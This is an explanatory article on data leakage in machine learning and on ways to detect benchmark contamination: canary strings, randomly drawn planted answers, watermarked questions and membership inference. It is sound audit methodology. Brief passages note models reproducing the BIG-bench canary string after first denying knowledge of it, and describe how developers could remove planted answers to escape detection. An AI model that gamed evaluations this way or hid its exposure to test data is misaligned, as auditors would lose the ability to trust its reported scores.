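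These models mostly suffer from label leakage. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues wrote about it in *Leakage in data mining* (2012), after disputes over several public competitions. Narayanan and two colleagues won one of these, the 2011 IJCNN Social Network Challenge, by identifying the people in an anonymised network.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leaks into eight types.

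| Type of leak | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers score a model on its own training data |
| Preprocessing on all the data | They copy rare cases to balance the classes and only then split the data, so copies land on both sides |
| Feature selection on all the data | They pick the most predictive genes using the test patients too |
| Duplicates | The same scan is in both the training and the test set |
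| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from the patient's blood pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | The test records are older than the training records |
| Dependence between training and test data | Tissue samples from one patient are on both sides |
| Sampling bias | A test for autism leaves out the borderline cases |

Only someone who knows the field can judge whether a feature is legitimate. DataEval's software guide *Data Leakage* gives the example of images from a targeting system that draws crosshairs on the picture. The crosshairs tend to appear once an operator has found a target, so a model can learn to detect the crosshairs instead of the target.

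Kapoor and Narayanan drew on 22 earlier reviews and counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. An earlier draft gave 329, which DataEval still repeats. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that this is a vast underestimate. Twenty of the 41 reviews on the list state how many papers they covered, and together they found errors in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. This rate can't be applied to science as a whole, because reviewers tend to choose areas where they expect errors, and a single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the papers.

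The count also doesn't show how much each leak mattered, but in research on predicting civil wars the effect was large. Kapoor and Narayanan checked four papers in leading political science journals that compared complex models with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Three of them filled in missing values using the training and test data together or reused data prepared that way, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as features. After correction, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four.

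### What a successful predictor proves

An auditor who suspects that the name of the hospital gives away the diagnosis can train a predictor on the name alone, test it on other patients, and compare it with the best constant guess, which uses only the base rate of the disease. If hospital and diagnosis were unrelated, no predictor could beat that guess on average. So if a predictor reliably beats it, the name must carry information about the diagnosis, even if nobody understands how the predictor works.

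Gupta and colleagues use this reasoning to find leaks in servers that encrypt web traffic. They have software search for a good way to predict the secret from what an outsider can observe, then test whether the resulting predictor beats the constant guess by a statistically significant margin, correcting for the number of tests.

The result also gives a number of bits. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label. Then, apart from sampling error,

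I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − average of −log₂ q(y|x)

The ideal predictor would make the two sides equal. A worse one has a larger average penalty, so it understates the leak.

A predictor's failure does not rule out a leak, because the predictor may be the wrong kind of model for the data or have too few examples to learn from. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier methods based on accuracy often missed leaks when the data was noisy or one class was rare.

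When a disease is rare, accuracy can fail to reveal a leak at all. Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients, and the disease affects 15% of patients at the first and 5% at the second. Always answering "healthy" is right 90% of the time, and knowing the hospital can't improve on that. But the hospital name provides about 0.02 bits of information per patient about the diagnosis, and ranking patients by hospital gives an AUC of about 0.64.

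Even a clear success doesn't show whether the hospital name is a legitimate input or whether the audited model used it. The name may be legitimate if, for example, doctors will know it when they use the model and the difference between the hospitals will last.

### Shuffling the labels

Some leaks come from the procedure rather than the data. In Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Claudia Perlich, who worked with Kaufman on the 2012 paper, discusses how well-meaning people can build models that look highly predictive even though they were trained on random data.

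Choosing features on the full dataset is an easy way to leak labels. If 50 patients have coin-toss labels and 10,000 coin-toss features, the feature that agrees best with the labels will usually match at least 38 of the 50, or 76%. If a researcher picks this feature before setting aside ten test patients, it will match about 76% of the test labels too, but only about half the labels of new patients.

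To find out whether a procedure does this, an auditor can:

1. reassign the labels to the records at random;
2. rerun every step that used the labels, including the choice of features and settings;
3. score the new model against the shuffled test labels;
4. repeat this many times and average the scores.

Shuffling removes any real relation between features and labels, so the average should be at chance level. In the example it would again be about 76%, which would show that the procedure leaks labels. An auditor who shuffles only after the features have been chosen will miss the problem.

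The check can't find an illegitimate feature, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between blood pressure drugs and blood pressure. It can also miss duplicates, because two copies of a scan will often get different labels after shuffling, so memorizing the first copy's label doesn't help predict the second's.

Labels can also leak when researchers cut long recordings into short segments and put segments of the same recording in both the training and test sets. If the auditor shuffles the labels segment by segment, recognising the recording no longer helps the model, and the score falls to chance. The auditor should instead give each recording one random label, shared by all its segments. A model that recognises recordings will then still score well, even though the labels are meaningless.

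### Knees, beer and the scanner

In a 2024 paper on shortcuts in medical imaging, Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health trained a fairly simple neural network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid beer and which avoid refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Hill and colleagues chose these targets because a knee shouldn't reveal either, so they could attribute the network's success to other information in the images.

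NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be 'double-edged sword' in medical research* (2024) lists race, gender, the city where the patient was X-rayed and the scanner model among the things a model can detect in an X-ray. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), from earlier that year, found that a network could identify the clinical centre from an X-ray in the same collection with over 95% accuracy. Patients and their outcomes differed significantly between centres, so recognising the centre helps to predict the outcome.

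The ceiling could still be above 0.5, because men and women have different knees and may have different drinking habits. A network that uses these differences is reading anatomy, but a doctor would learn nothing about beer from it. A predictor trained on centre, scanner, sex and age alone would show how high a score such information can produce. If it also reached about 0.73, there would be no reason to think that the network had found anything else.

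Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the team's attempts to remove the clues as only marginally successful, because the network used other patterns instead. It could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. So if an auditor removes one suspected clue and the score holds up, the model may still have used that clue.

### COVID-19 without the lungs

Early in the pandemic, researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with up to 98% accuracy. Most of them took their COVID-19 images from one public repository and their other images from elsewhere. The team that reported 98% used 50 COVID-19 images and 50 healthy ones, and took the healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays. A network could do well on that test by distinguishing children from adults.

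Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could recognise the source of an image without seeing the disease. They used the COVID-19 repository, which then had 144 usable images, and three other collections. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then covered the middle with a 300-by-300-pixel black square, which hid most of the lungs. A network trained to name the collection separated the COVID-19 repository from the other three with AUCs of 0.93, 0.99 and 0.99.

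In most of the published tests, identifying an image's source was enough to give the diagnosis. The earlier networks may also have used the lungs, but we can't tell from their scores, because a network could have scored about as well without them. By comparison, a team that collected both kinds of image itself reported an AUC of 0.80.

Maguolo and Nanni also tried to design a fairer test. They left one of the three ordinary collections out of training, then tested whether the network could distinguish that collection's images from unseen COVID-19 images, again with the lungs covered. The AUC fell to 0.68 and 0.62 for two of the collections, and to about 0.4 for the children's X-rays.

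An AUC well below 0.5 means the network ranked the images the wrong way round. It had learned what the two ordinary training collections looked like and treated anything else as COVID-19, and the children's X-rays looked least like those collections. So recognizing an image's source can lower a score as well as raise it, depending on which images are in the test. Maguolo and Nanni concluded that a fair test might be very hard to build from these collections.

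Later researchers have repeated the masking experiment on other kinds of images. *Mask of Truth* confirms that the experiment gives strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. In photographs of the eye, the scores gave no sign that a glaucoma detector was using shortcuts, but other analyses in the study suggested that it might be. The study also warns against relying on heat maps of which parts of an image influenced a model, because a model can use the wrong feature of the right part.

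### Brain signals and random numbers

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several research groups have trained models to turn EEG recordings of people reading into the text they read, hoping to help patients who cannot speak. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked whether such models use the EEG signal by replacing the recordings with random numbers.

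The researchers used ZuCo, a public dataset of EEG recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, with no sentence in both the training and test data. They tried three language models, BART, Pegasus and T5, each with an added component to process the EEG. They trained the models on noise as well as testing them on it, so that the test noise would resemble data the models had been trained on.

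The table shows their BLEU-1 scores, which are roughly the percentage of generated words that occur in the correct sentence.

| Model | Trained and tested on EEG | Trained on EEG, tested on noise | Trained and tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, given the true previous words | 39.3 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| Pegasus, given the true previous words | 38.2 | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| T5, given the true previous words | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
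| BART on its own | 13.7 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus on its own | 8.5 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| T5 on its own | 16.6 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

The upper three rows use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct previous words before it predicts each new one. This is normal in training, but in a test it gives the model most of the answer. Earlier studies had used it in their evaluations, and it roughly tripled BART's score. With teacher forcing, BART produced the same garbled sentence for a film review from EEG as from noise. Without it, BART turned the same review into a sentence about a man elected to the House of Representatives.

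T5 on its own may be an exception, since it did about one point better with EEG than with noise. Jo and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so this may be chance. In a second mix of reading tasks, the model trained and tested on EEG differed from the one trained and tested on noise by only half a point.

Evaluation has since become stricter. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists recommendations from a follow-up by Jo and colleagues, who suggest comparing against noise of the same dimensions, testing without teacher forcing, and reporting confidence intervals. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) adopts the random baseline and adds a statistical significance test.

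Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test with eight models and found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise on ZuCo. They blame the dataset, because brain signals drift from day to day and ZuCo has no repeated readings that would let a model learn what stays the same. So they recorded people silently recalling sentences over eight days, with each sentence repeated 4 or 16 times. They trained models to turn a recording into a numerical summary of the sentence's meaning, and measured its correlation with the true summary. The correlations were between 0.09 and 0.17 with EEG and below 0.07 with noise.

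This is some evidence that EEG contains usable information about sentences, but Zhang and colleagues may not have rerun the noise baseline on the new dataset. For each of the eight models, they report the same noise score on it as on ZuCo, to the last decimal, which would be unlikely if the runs were separate. They also split the data by session, and the sentences recur between sessions, so a model could apparently succeed by recognising sentences from its training, which is much easier than reading new ones.

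A model can also beat noise without reading language. Random numbers lack everything in the recording, including muscle activity and slow changes as a person tires. If the sentences always came in the same order, those slow changes alone could help identify them. A stricter control would swap in real EEG from the same person, recorded at the same point in another session while they recalled a different sentence.

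### Keeping each recording on one side

Zhang and colleagues found that recordings are most alike when they come from the same person on the same day, and that recalling the same sentence makes them only slightly more alike. With any signal like this, a model can easily score well by recognizing the recording if pieces of it are in both the training and the test data. A grouped split prevents this by keeping everything from one person, device or recording in the same set.

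In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) measured the effect of leakage on systems that identify drones by their radio signals, whose published accuracies often exceed 95%. Shulman trained a classifier to tell two types of drone apart, using four recordings of each from DroneRF, a public dataset with only ten independent recordings. When segments of the same recording could appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier's macro-F1 score was 0.74, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. When Shulman held out one whole recording at a time, the score was 0.46.

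Shulman showed how this comes about by simulating recordings with 20 features, only one of which differed between the two classes. The best possible accuracy on a new recording was about 65%. The other 19 features were unrelated to the class, but each recording had its own typical values for them, just as a real recording has its own background noise. Shulman then increased these differences between recordings.

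| Strength of the differences | Segments split at random | Whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 49.7% |

With segments split at random, the classifier far exceeds the 65% ceiling. The 19 irrelevant features identify the recording, and the classifier has learned each recording's label. This is easy when there are few recordings. By a theorem of Thomas Cover's, a flat boundary can almost always separate N points in p dimensions by their labels, whatever the labels are, if N is at most p. Here there were 16 recordings and 19 irrelevant features. Using 64 recordings lowered the score only a little, to 97.2%, because Shulman's classifier isn't limited to flat boundaries.

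The grouped scores are misleading too, because they fall to chance although 65% is achievable. With so few recordings, the differences between them obscure the one useful feature. A grouped score measures what this classifier learned from this data, and training on more recordings might improve it.

The drone result has the same limitation. Shulman's 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.47 was calculated by resampling segments as if they were independent, although they came from only eight recordings. Holding out one recording also leaves less training data for its type of drone. A classifier that had learned nothing and always chose the type with more data would be wrong nearly every time, so a score slightly below chance has no special meaning. The safe conclusion is that the 0.74 is no evidence that the classifier can identify a drone in a new recording.

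Sometimes the data don't allow a grouped split. DroneRF has only one recording without a drone, so to test whether a model can detect a drone, segments of that recording had to be in both the training and test sets. When Shulman grouped the other recordings, the detection AUC fell only from 0.985 to 0.978, but this doesn't rule out leakage because the recording without a drone was still split.

### Choosing the groups

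Sometimes the groups to keep on one side of the split are related proteins rather than people or recordings. Kapoor and Narayanan mention models that predict what a protein does, where related proteins on both sides of the split cause the leak. Models that predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein have a similar problem. In 2025 Graber and colleagues published a version of PDBbind, the usual training collection for such models, without the entries that closely resembled those in the standard test. When they retrained leading models on it, the scores dropped substantially, while their own new model still did well. Removing data also leaves a model with less to learn from, so an auditor who tries this should also retrain the model on the original data with the same number of entries removed at random, and compare the two drops.

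Grouping images by the wrong unit can leave a leak in place. In their second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni first kept all images of a patient together, and then all images uploaded by the same doctor, so that recognising a hospital or an X-ray machine wouldn't help the network. For two of the three collections the AUC was the same either way, and for the children's X-rays it was 0.42 when grouped by patient and 0.36 when grouped by doctor. Neither grouping could help much, because all the COVID-19 images still came from one repository and all the others from elsewhere.

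Which groups to use depends on what the developer claims. If a heart monitor spends its first week learning its wearer's normal rhythm, it will already have data from that person in real use, so training on a person's first week and testing on the second is fair. If the developer claims that the monitor works on new wearers from the first minute, the test has to use people who are not in the training data.

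## Planting random strings and random answers before a test is published

Only people who control a model's training can retrain it with shuffled labels or a stricter split. Anyone else has to estimate what the model would have scored without a leak, and that estimate can easily be wrong. The designers of a test can avoid this problem by adding something randomly chosen to the test files before they publish them, such as a string of digits or an arbitrary answer. Knowledge and skill don't help a model predict a random choice, so the designers can calculate the false positive rate without knowing anything about the model.

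### Ranking the true string among the alternatives

Suppose a news website adds a random nine-digit number to each article it publishes. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how to check whether a model trained on an article. The auditor ranks all billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each in that place, from most to least probable. If the true number ranks near the top, that suggests the model trained on the article.

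Let N be the number of possible strings, and suppose the auditor flags the model if the true string is among its top k. Then

false positive rate ≤ k/N

The proof is short.

1. Take any model whose training did not depend on the draw. It would rank the N strings in the same order whichever one the designers had drawn.
2. At most k strings can be in its top k.
3. The designers were equally likely to draw each of the N strings, so the probability that they drew one of those k is at most k/N.
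4. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over the randomness in training.

If several strings tie, the auditor should give them all the worst of the tied positions, so that ties can't produce a false accusation.

The proof holds even if the model's outputs are biased, for example toward numbers that start with 4. It requires only that the designers drew the string uniformly at random and that the model's training was independent of the draw. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with membership inference, which aims to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on some ordinary text. They argue that nobody can put a limit on the false positive rate of membership inference, because the text was not drawn at random.

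Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had proposed the ranking earlier, as a way to measure how much a language model memorises. They express the result as exposure:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

If the true number ranks 1,000th out of a billion, the exposure is about 20 bits and the false positive rate is one in a million. In general, a model that never saw the string reaches an exposure of e bits with probability at most 2⁻ᵉ. These are the same bits as in the message bound, so a model must have received at least 19 bits of information about the number to reach an exposure of 20 bits at least half the time.

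Ranking a billion numbers takes a lot of computing, so the auditor can instead rank the true number against a random sample of alternatives. If it ranks above 999 random alternatives, the false positive rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

The independence condition is easy to break. If readers cite an article by its number, a model can learn the number from their pages without training on the article. The auditor can still conclude that the number reached the model, but not that the article did. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using random-looking text that nobody except a web crawler is likely to read, such as a string hidden in a page's HTML.

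### Canary strings

The best-known planted string is in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks from 2022. Its designers put the same long hexadecimal identifier, called a canary string, into every task for filtering and detection. Chen and colleagues explain that developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes the string as a way to find out whether a model trained on the evaluation data, because a model that can produce the string must have encountered it somewhere.

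These purposes conflict to some extent. Filtering works best if the string is well known and easy to find, but people also copy well-known strings onto pages that contain no test questions. If a developer deletes the string and keeps the questions, the model trains on the test but can't reproduce the string.

To probe a model for a canary string, an auditor can:

1. turn off web search and other tools, so that the model can't look the string up;
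2. ask for the string, or give the model the words that normally precede it, without including any of the random characters;
3. try several wordings and ask more than once;
4. compare the answers with the true string, character by character.

The result of asking a model for a planted string can depend on whether it can search the web and how the tester words the request. When one tester asked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for the BIG-bench string on Meta's own website in 2024, the site ran a web search. On a site without search, the model first replied that it had no specific knowledge of the string, then gave it correctly when the tester asked it to try. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini didn't recognise the benchmark when the tester wrote its name in all capitals.

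Repeated attempts barely affect the false positive rate. A randomly generated UUID has 122 random bits, so the chance that one of a thousand guesses is correct is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. Even a partial match is strong evidence, because the chance of guessing the first eight hexadecimal digits is about 1 in 4.3 billion.

### A canary that is easier to guess than it looks

A long string isn't necessarily random. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently depending on their names. Its canary string has 28 characters and uses 16 different symbols. Morla and colleagues calculate the probability of the string appearing by chance at a given position in a text as 16⁻²⁸, or about 1.9 × 10⁻³⁴, which means about 2 × 10⁻²² expected occurrences in a trillion characters of random text.

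But the first 22 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that knows the benchmark's name and the usual format of canary strings could write them without having seen the string. Only the last six characters look random. If they are random hexadecimal digits, the chance of guessing them is 16⁻⁶, or about 1 in 17 million.

Morla and colleagues also flag near misses, because a model may remember a string imperfectly. Their rule accepts up to four changed characters out of 28. A model that invented a string but got the first 22 characters right would therefore need to match only two of the last six, which random digits do about 5% of the time.

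The rule flagged none of 528 pieces of text written by models. The closest had a similarity of 0.308, far below the threshold of 0.85, but nobody had asked those models for the string. The rule seems safe for its intended use, which is screening the logs that people submit to a leaderboard. An auditor who asks a model directly for the string should require an exact match or count only the random characters.

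The location of the string matters too. Morla and colleagues put the same string in their public code repository and on every item in the private half of the test. If a model reproduces it, the developer's web crawler most likely visited the repository. They would treat this as evidence of a leak of the private items only if the developer never had access to the repository, which is hard to establish for a public website. A separate string for the private items would have made it easy to distinguish the two cases.

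### Models that know the BIG-bench string

People have gotten models from four companies to output the BIG-bench string. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a short blog post, reports that the base version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both produced it. Others have reported the same for Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Opus 4.5. Alice Blair, in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro produces it reliably.

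There is independent evidence that GPT-4's training data included test material. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says in a footnote that parts of BIG-bench got into the training set by mistake, and that OpenAI therefore left the benchmark out of its reported results. According to the blog post, GPT-4's base version could recall large parts of the code for 4 of 19 tasks, including one on simple arithmetic.

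The post's evidence doesn't support its general conclusion that models do well on benchmarks because they trained on the test data. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the post mentions only the string, and OpenAI had excluded BIG-bench from GPT-4's results.

Blair infers from the string that Google probably trained Gemini 3 Pro on a broad set of benchmark data. But the string could also have come from pages that contain no test questions. According to *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company filters its training data by searching for the contents of tests instead of canary strings. Orr argues that this method is stronger because it also catches test questions copied to a page without the string. The filter would not remove pages that contain only the string, and there are many such pages because people quote it in blog posts about AI evaluation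 and several later benchmarks built their own canary strings around it.

The BIG-bench string has therefore lost the independence that the ranking proof requires. A model that reproduces it has almost certainly trained on a page containing it, but that page could be a test file, a transcript of another model taking a test, or an essay on canary strings. To show that a model trained on the answers, an auditor needs evidence about the answers themselves, such as the task code that GPT-4 reproduced.

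Critics say Google should filter out pages that contain the canary string as well as copies of the test, because a page with the string may contain useful hints about the test even if it isn't a copy. The Claude results are harder to explain, since Anthropic's public statements suggest that it does filter on canary strings.

Developers of other models also search their training data for test content. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from Nvidia, describes comparing the data for the later stages of training with the questions from 30 benchmarks, then having a language model judge the suspicious pairs. The developers chose this approach because a search for exact strings misses paraphrases and translations. They removed 20,671 samples, which were only 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions (6% of the total) from 22 of the 30 benchmarks.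 A canary filter can remove leaked copies of a private test that the developer has never seen, but a content filter can't, because it needs the test questions.

### When the model doesn't know the string

A model's failure to produce a canary string is only weak evidence that it never trained on the test. Whoever copied the questions may have left the string out, the model may have seen it too few times to memorise it, or the developer may have trained the model to refuse to repeat it. As Chen and colleagues note, canary strings are no use against a developer who deliberately leaks test data into training.

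A planted string can also be too conspicuous, in which case a developer can remove it before training and the audit will find nothing. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem for models trained on DNA sequences. The paper inserts 100 random sequences into the training data, up to 20 times each, and measures how well simple statistics, such as the proportions of the four DNA letters, separate them from real sequences.

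### Random answers

A planted answer is harder to remove than a planted string because it looks like part of the test. The earlier check on wrong answer keys used the same idea, but with accidental mistakes. Models and test writers often make the same mistakes, so nobody knew how often a model that had never seen the key would match a wrong answer in it. If the designers draw the answers at random, they know exactly how often to expect such a match.

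Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, named their method after the packs of dye that banks hide among banknotes to stain stolen money. It works as follows:

1. Choose B trigger phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!"
2. For each phrase, draw one of the K answer options at random.
3. Add the phrase to a group of questions and make the drawn option their official answer, whether or not it is correct.
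4. Mix these questions into the test and publish it.
5. When a model takes the test, find the option it picks most often for each phrase, and count the phrases for which this is the drawn option.

A model that trained on the test may learn to pick the drawn option whenever it sees the phrase. For a clean model, one that didn't train on the test, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution with B draws and success probability 1/K. The proof is similar to the one for ranked strings. A clean model's favourite option for each phrase would be the same whatever the designers had drawn, so each draw matches it with probability 1/K, and the draws are independent. A model that always answers A is therefore no more likely to get many matches than any other clean model, though it would match every phrase if the designers had made A the answer each time instead of drawing at random.

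With eight phrases and ten options, the probability that a clean model gets at least seven matches is

8 × (1/10)⁷ × (9/10) + (1/10)⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷

or about 7 in ten million. An auditor who applied this rule to 1,000 clean models would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of accusing even one of them.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used part of MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, and Big-Bench-Hard, for which they counted seven options. After one pass of training on the test, every model matched all eight phrases, except that Llama 3.1 8B matched seven on MMLU-Pro. Before training, no model matched more than one.

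When Cheng and colleagues used only one phrase on MMLU-Pro, two of the five clean models matched it, so a single phrase was not enough. Adding more questions with the same phrase doesn't solve this, because they all share one random draw and only make it easier to see which option the model prefers.

The method also works for open-ended questions if the designers can sort the responses into classes. For Alpaca, a set of general instructions, Cheng and colleagues used ten classes based on how the response begins. With six phrases, they caught every contaminated model at a false positive rate of 0.127%, which corresponds to requiring at least four matches.

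Every model is checked against the same randomly drawn answers, so false positives can occur together. If many clean models tend to choose the same options and the draw happens to select those options, the check will flag them all. Flags on several models are therefore not independent evidence.

These experiments were also fairly easy for the method because, in the main ones, the models trained only on the test. A developer who contaminates a model by accident usually mixes a few copies of a test into a vast amount of other text. Cheng and colleagues came closer to this in further experiments, where they mixed the test with a much larger dataset.

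### What planted answers do to the score

In the experiments, the planted questions replaced a tenth of the test. They don't measure any skill, so the designers have to exclude them from a model's score. Outsiders can't do this unless they know which questions are planted, and once that is public, developers can remove them.

Suppose outsiders score models on the whole published file. A perfect clean model would get all the real questions right, which make up 90% of the file. On the rest, the randomly drawn option is also the correct one about a tenth of the time, so the highest score a clean model can expect is about 91%. A score well above that would be evidence of a leak.

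Before Cheng and colleagues added any phrases, one pass of training on the MMLU-Pro questions raised Llama 2 7B's score from 16.1% to 47.5%. With the planted questions in the test, one pass of training raised how often the model picked the randomly drawn option from 9.2% to 97.5%.

### Watermarked questions

Designers can also hide a random pattern in the wording of the real questions. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) have a language model reword every question before the test is public. For each new token, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random division of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The program adds a fixed amount to the model's scores for the green tokens before converting all the scores into probabilities, which makes the model more likely to pick a green token.

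Readers notice nothing unusual in the reworded questions. One original question asks the reader to complete a sentence about what, besides mass, determines an object's acceleration. The reworded version reads "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", and 73% of its tokens are green.

To test a model, the auditor feeds it the reworded questions and records its most probable next token at each point in the text. The auditor then uses the key to check whether each prediction is green. A model that was never trained on the questions has no information about the key, so about half of its predictions will be green. A model that memorised some of the wording will predict the tokens that come next in the text, most of which are green.

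For a clean model, the number of green predictions follows a binomial distribution with a success probability of 1/2. With 10,000 predictions, the expected count is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the auditor counts 5,155, the p-value is about 0.001, meaning a clean model would produce a count at least this high about once in a thousand draws of the key. This calculation treats the predictions as independent, so the auditor counts each combination of preceding tokens and predicted token only once.

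Sander and colleagues describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is not contaminated. This confuses the false positive rate with the share of flagged models that are not contaminated.

They tested the method on billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens. They added watermarked versions of three benchmarks, about 500,000 tokens in total, during training and varied the number of repetitions. When the contamination raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 5 percentage points, the p-value was about 0.001. Models without contamination had p-values near 0.5, as expected. The method detects memorised wording, so a leak too small to affect the score much may also be too small to detect.

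Rewording barely changed how existing models scored on ARC-Easy, even when 80% of the tokens were green, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. On a sample of 5,000 MMLU questions, one small Llama model's score rose from 38% to 42%. The same rise occurred when Sander and colleagues reworded the questions without a watermark, so it came from the new wording rather than the green tokens. They suggest tailoring the instructions to each benchmark and having people check the results.

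### Proving that the choice was random

All these calculations assume that the designers made their random choice before anyone trained the model. Outsiders have to trust that they did. A dishonest accuser could try 1,000 watermark keys on a clean model and report the best, which would typically have a p-value of around 0.001. Someone who picked the "random" targets after seeing which options a model chose most often could make the model match all eight phrases.

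The designers can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the key or the list of targets together with the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents if they are too unpredictable to guess, and in practice nobody can later find a different file with the same code. Morla and colleagues already do something similar with their private questions, so that others can check that nobody has swapped them. A list of eight targets with ten options each has only 100 million possibilities, so the designers would have to add a long random string to it before computing the hash. Otherwise a developer could try every list until one produced the published code.

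To prove an accusation, the test's designers eventually have to reveal the key or the targets. Developers can then use them to clean up copies of the test, so the evidence is most useful against models that already exist by then.

### Choosing a method

| | Canary string | Random answers | Watermarked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before publication | Add one line to each file | Write extra questions and draw their answers | Reword every question and check the result |
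| Access needed to test a model | Ability to ask it questions | Ability to ask it questions | Its most probable next token at every point in the text |
| Effect on the test | None | Planted questions must be left out of the score | New wording can change some scores |
| Someone copies only the questions and answers | String is lost | Still works | Still works |
| Someone rewords the questions | String is usually lost | Works only if the phrases survive | Watermark is mostly lost |
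| Deliberate removal | Delete one line | Find the planted questions | Reword everything |

A canary string takes almost no effort to add and helps honest developers filter their data, so test makers have little reason to leave it out. Random answers are better suited to proving contamination in a commercial model, because the auditor needs only the model's answers. Anyone can run a watermark check on an open model, but for a closed one the developer has to run it or hand over the model's predictions, and an accused developer may refuse.

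Removing planted answers takes some effort. A developer could search for phrases that recur in many questions, or run a strong model on the test and drop the questions where it confidently disagrees with the official answer. The second method would work better on an easy test than on one where strong models are often wrong. A developer who used either method could no longer claim that the contamination was accidental.

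Rewording is the most serious weakness, because it can happen without any intention to cheat. Websites paraphrase and translate test questions, and developers generate training data with models that may have seen those questions. Sander and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on reworded questions raised scores on the original test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training on duplicates of questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, raised scores by 22 percentage points, and reworded duplicates worked as well as exact ones. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and MBPP, a set of programming tasks, exact duplicates helped more than reworded ones. On a test like MuSR, a model could therefore benefit fully from leaked questions without seeing the canary string or the watermarked wording.

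## Testing for earlier exposure when nothing was planted

Most published tests contain no planted strings or random answers, so an auditor has to look for signs of exposure in the ordinary questions. One possible sign is that the model predicts the text of the questions unusually well. A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, and its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so an auditor using membership inference concludes that the model trained on a text if the loss is low enough.

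### Why a low loss doesn't prove training

A model can have a low loss on text it never trained on, for example because the wording is predictable. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat membership inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose the developer had collected the text, then tossed a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false positive rate is the probability that a model trained without the text would still be flagged for its low loss. Measuring this rate directly would require training many such models. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and training even one model would cost too much.

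Many researchers instead measure how often the check flags comparison texts that the model can't have seen, usually ones written after its training ended. This gives the false positive rate for those texts, which may differ from the rate for the text in question. Suppose half of all models trained without the text in question would happen to have a loss of 0 on it and the other half a loss of 1, while every comparison text has a loss of 1. A rule that flags losses below 0.5 never flags a comparison text, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, but for the text in question it is 50%.

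Newer texts also differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of comparing texts from before 2017 with texts from after the start of 2023. The newer texts describe events such as the flight of a Chinese balloon over North America in early 2023. An older model will predict the newer texts less accurately even if it never trained on the older ones.

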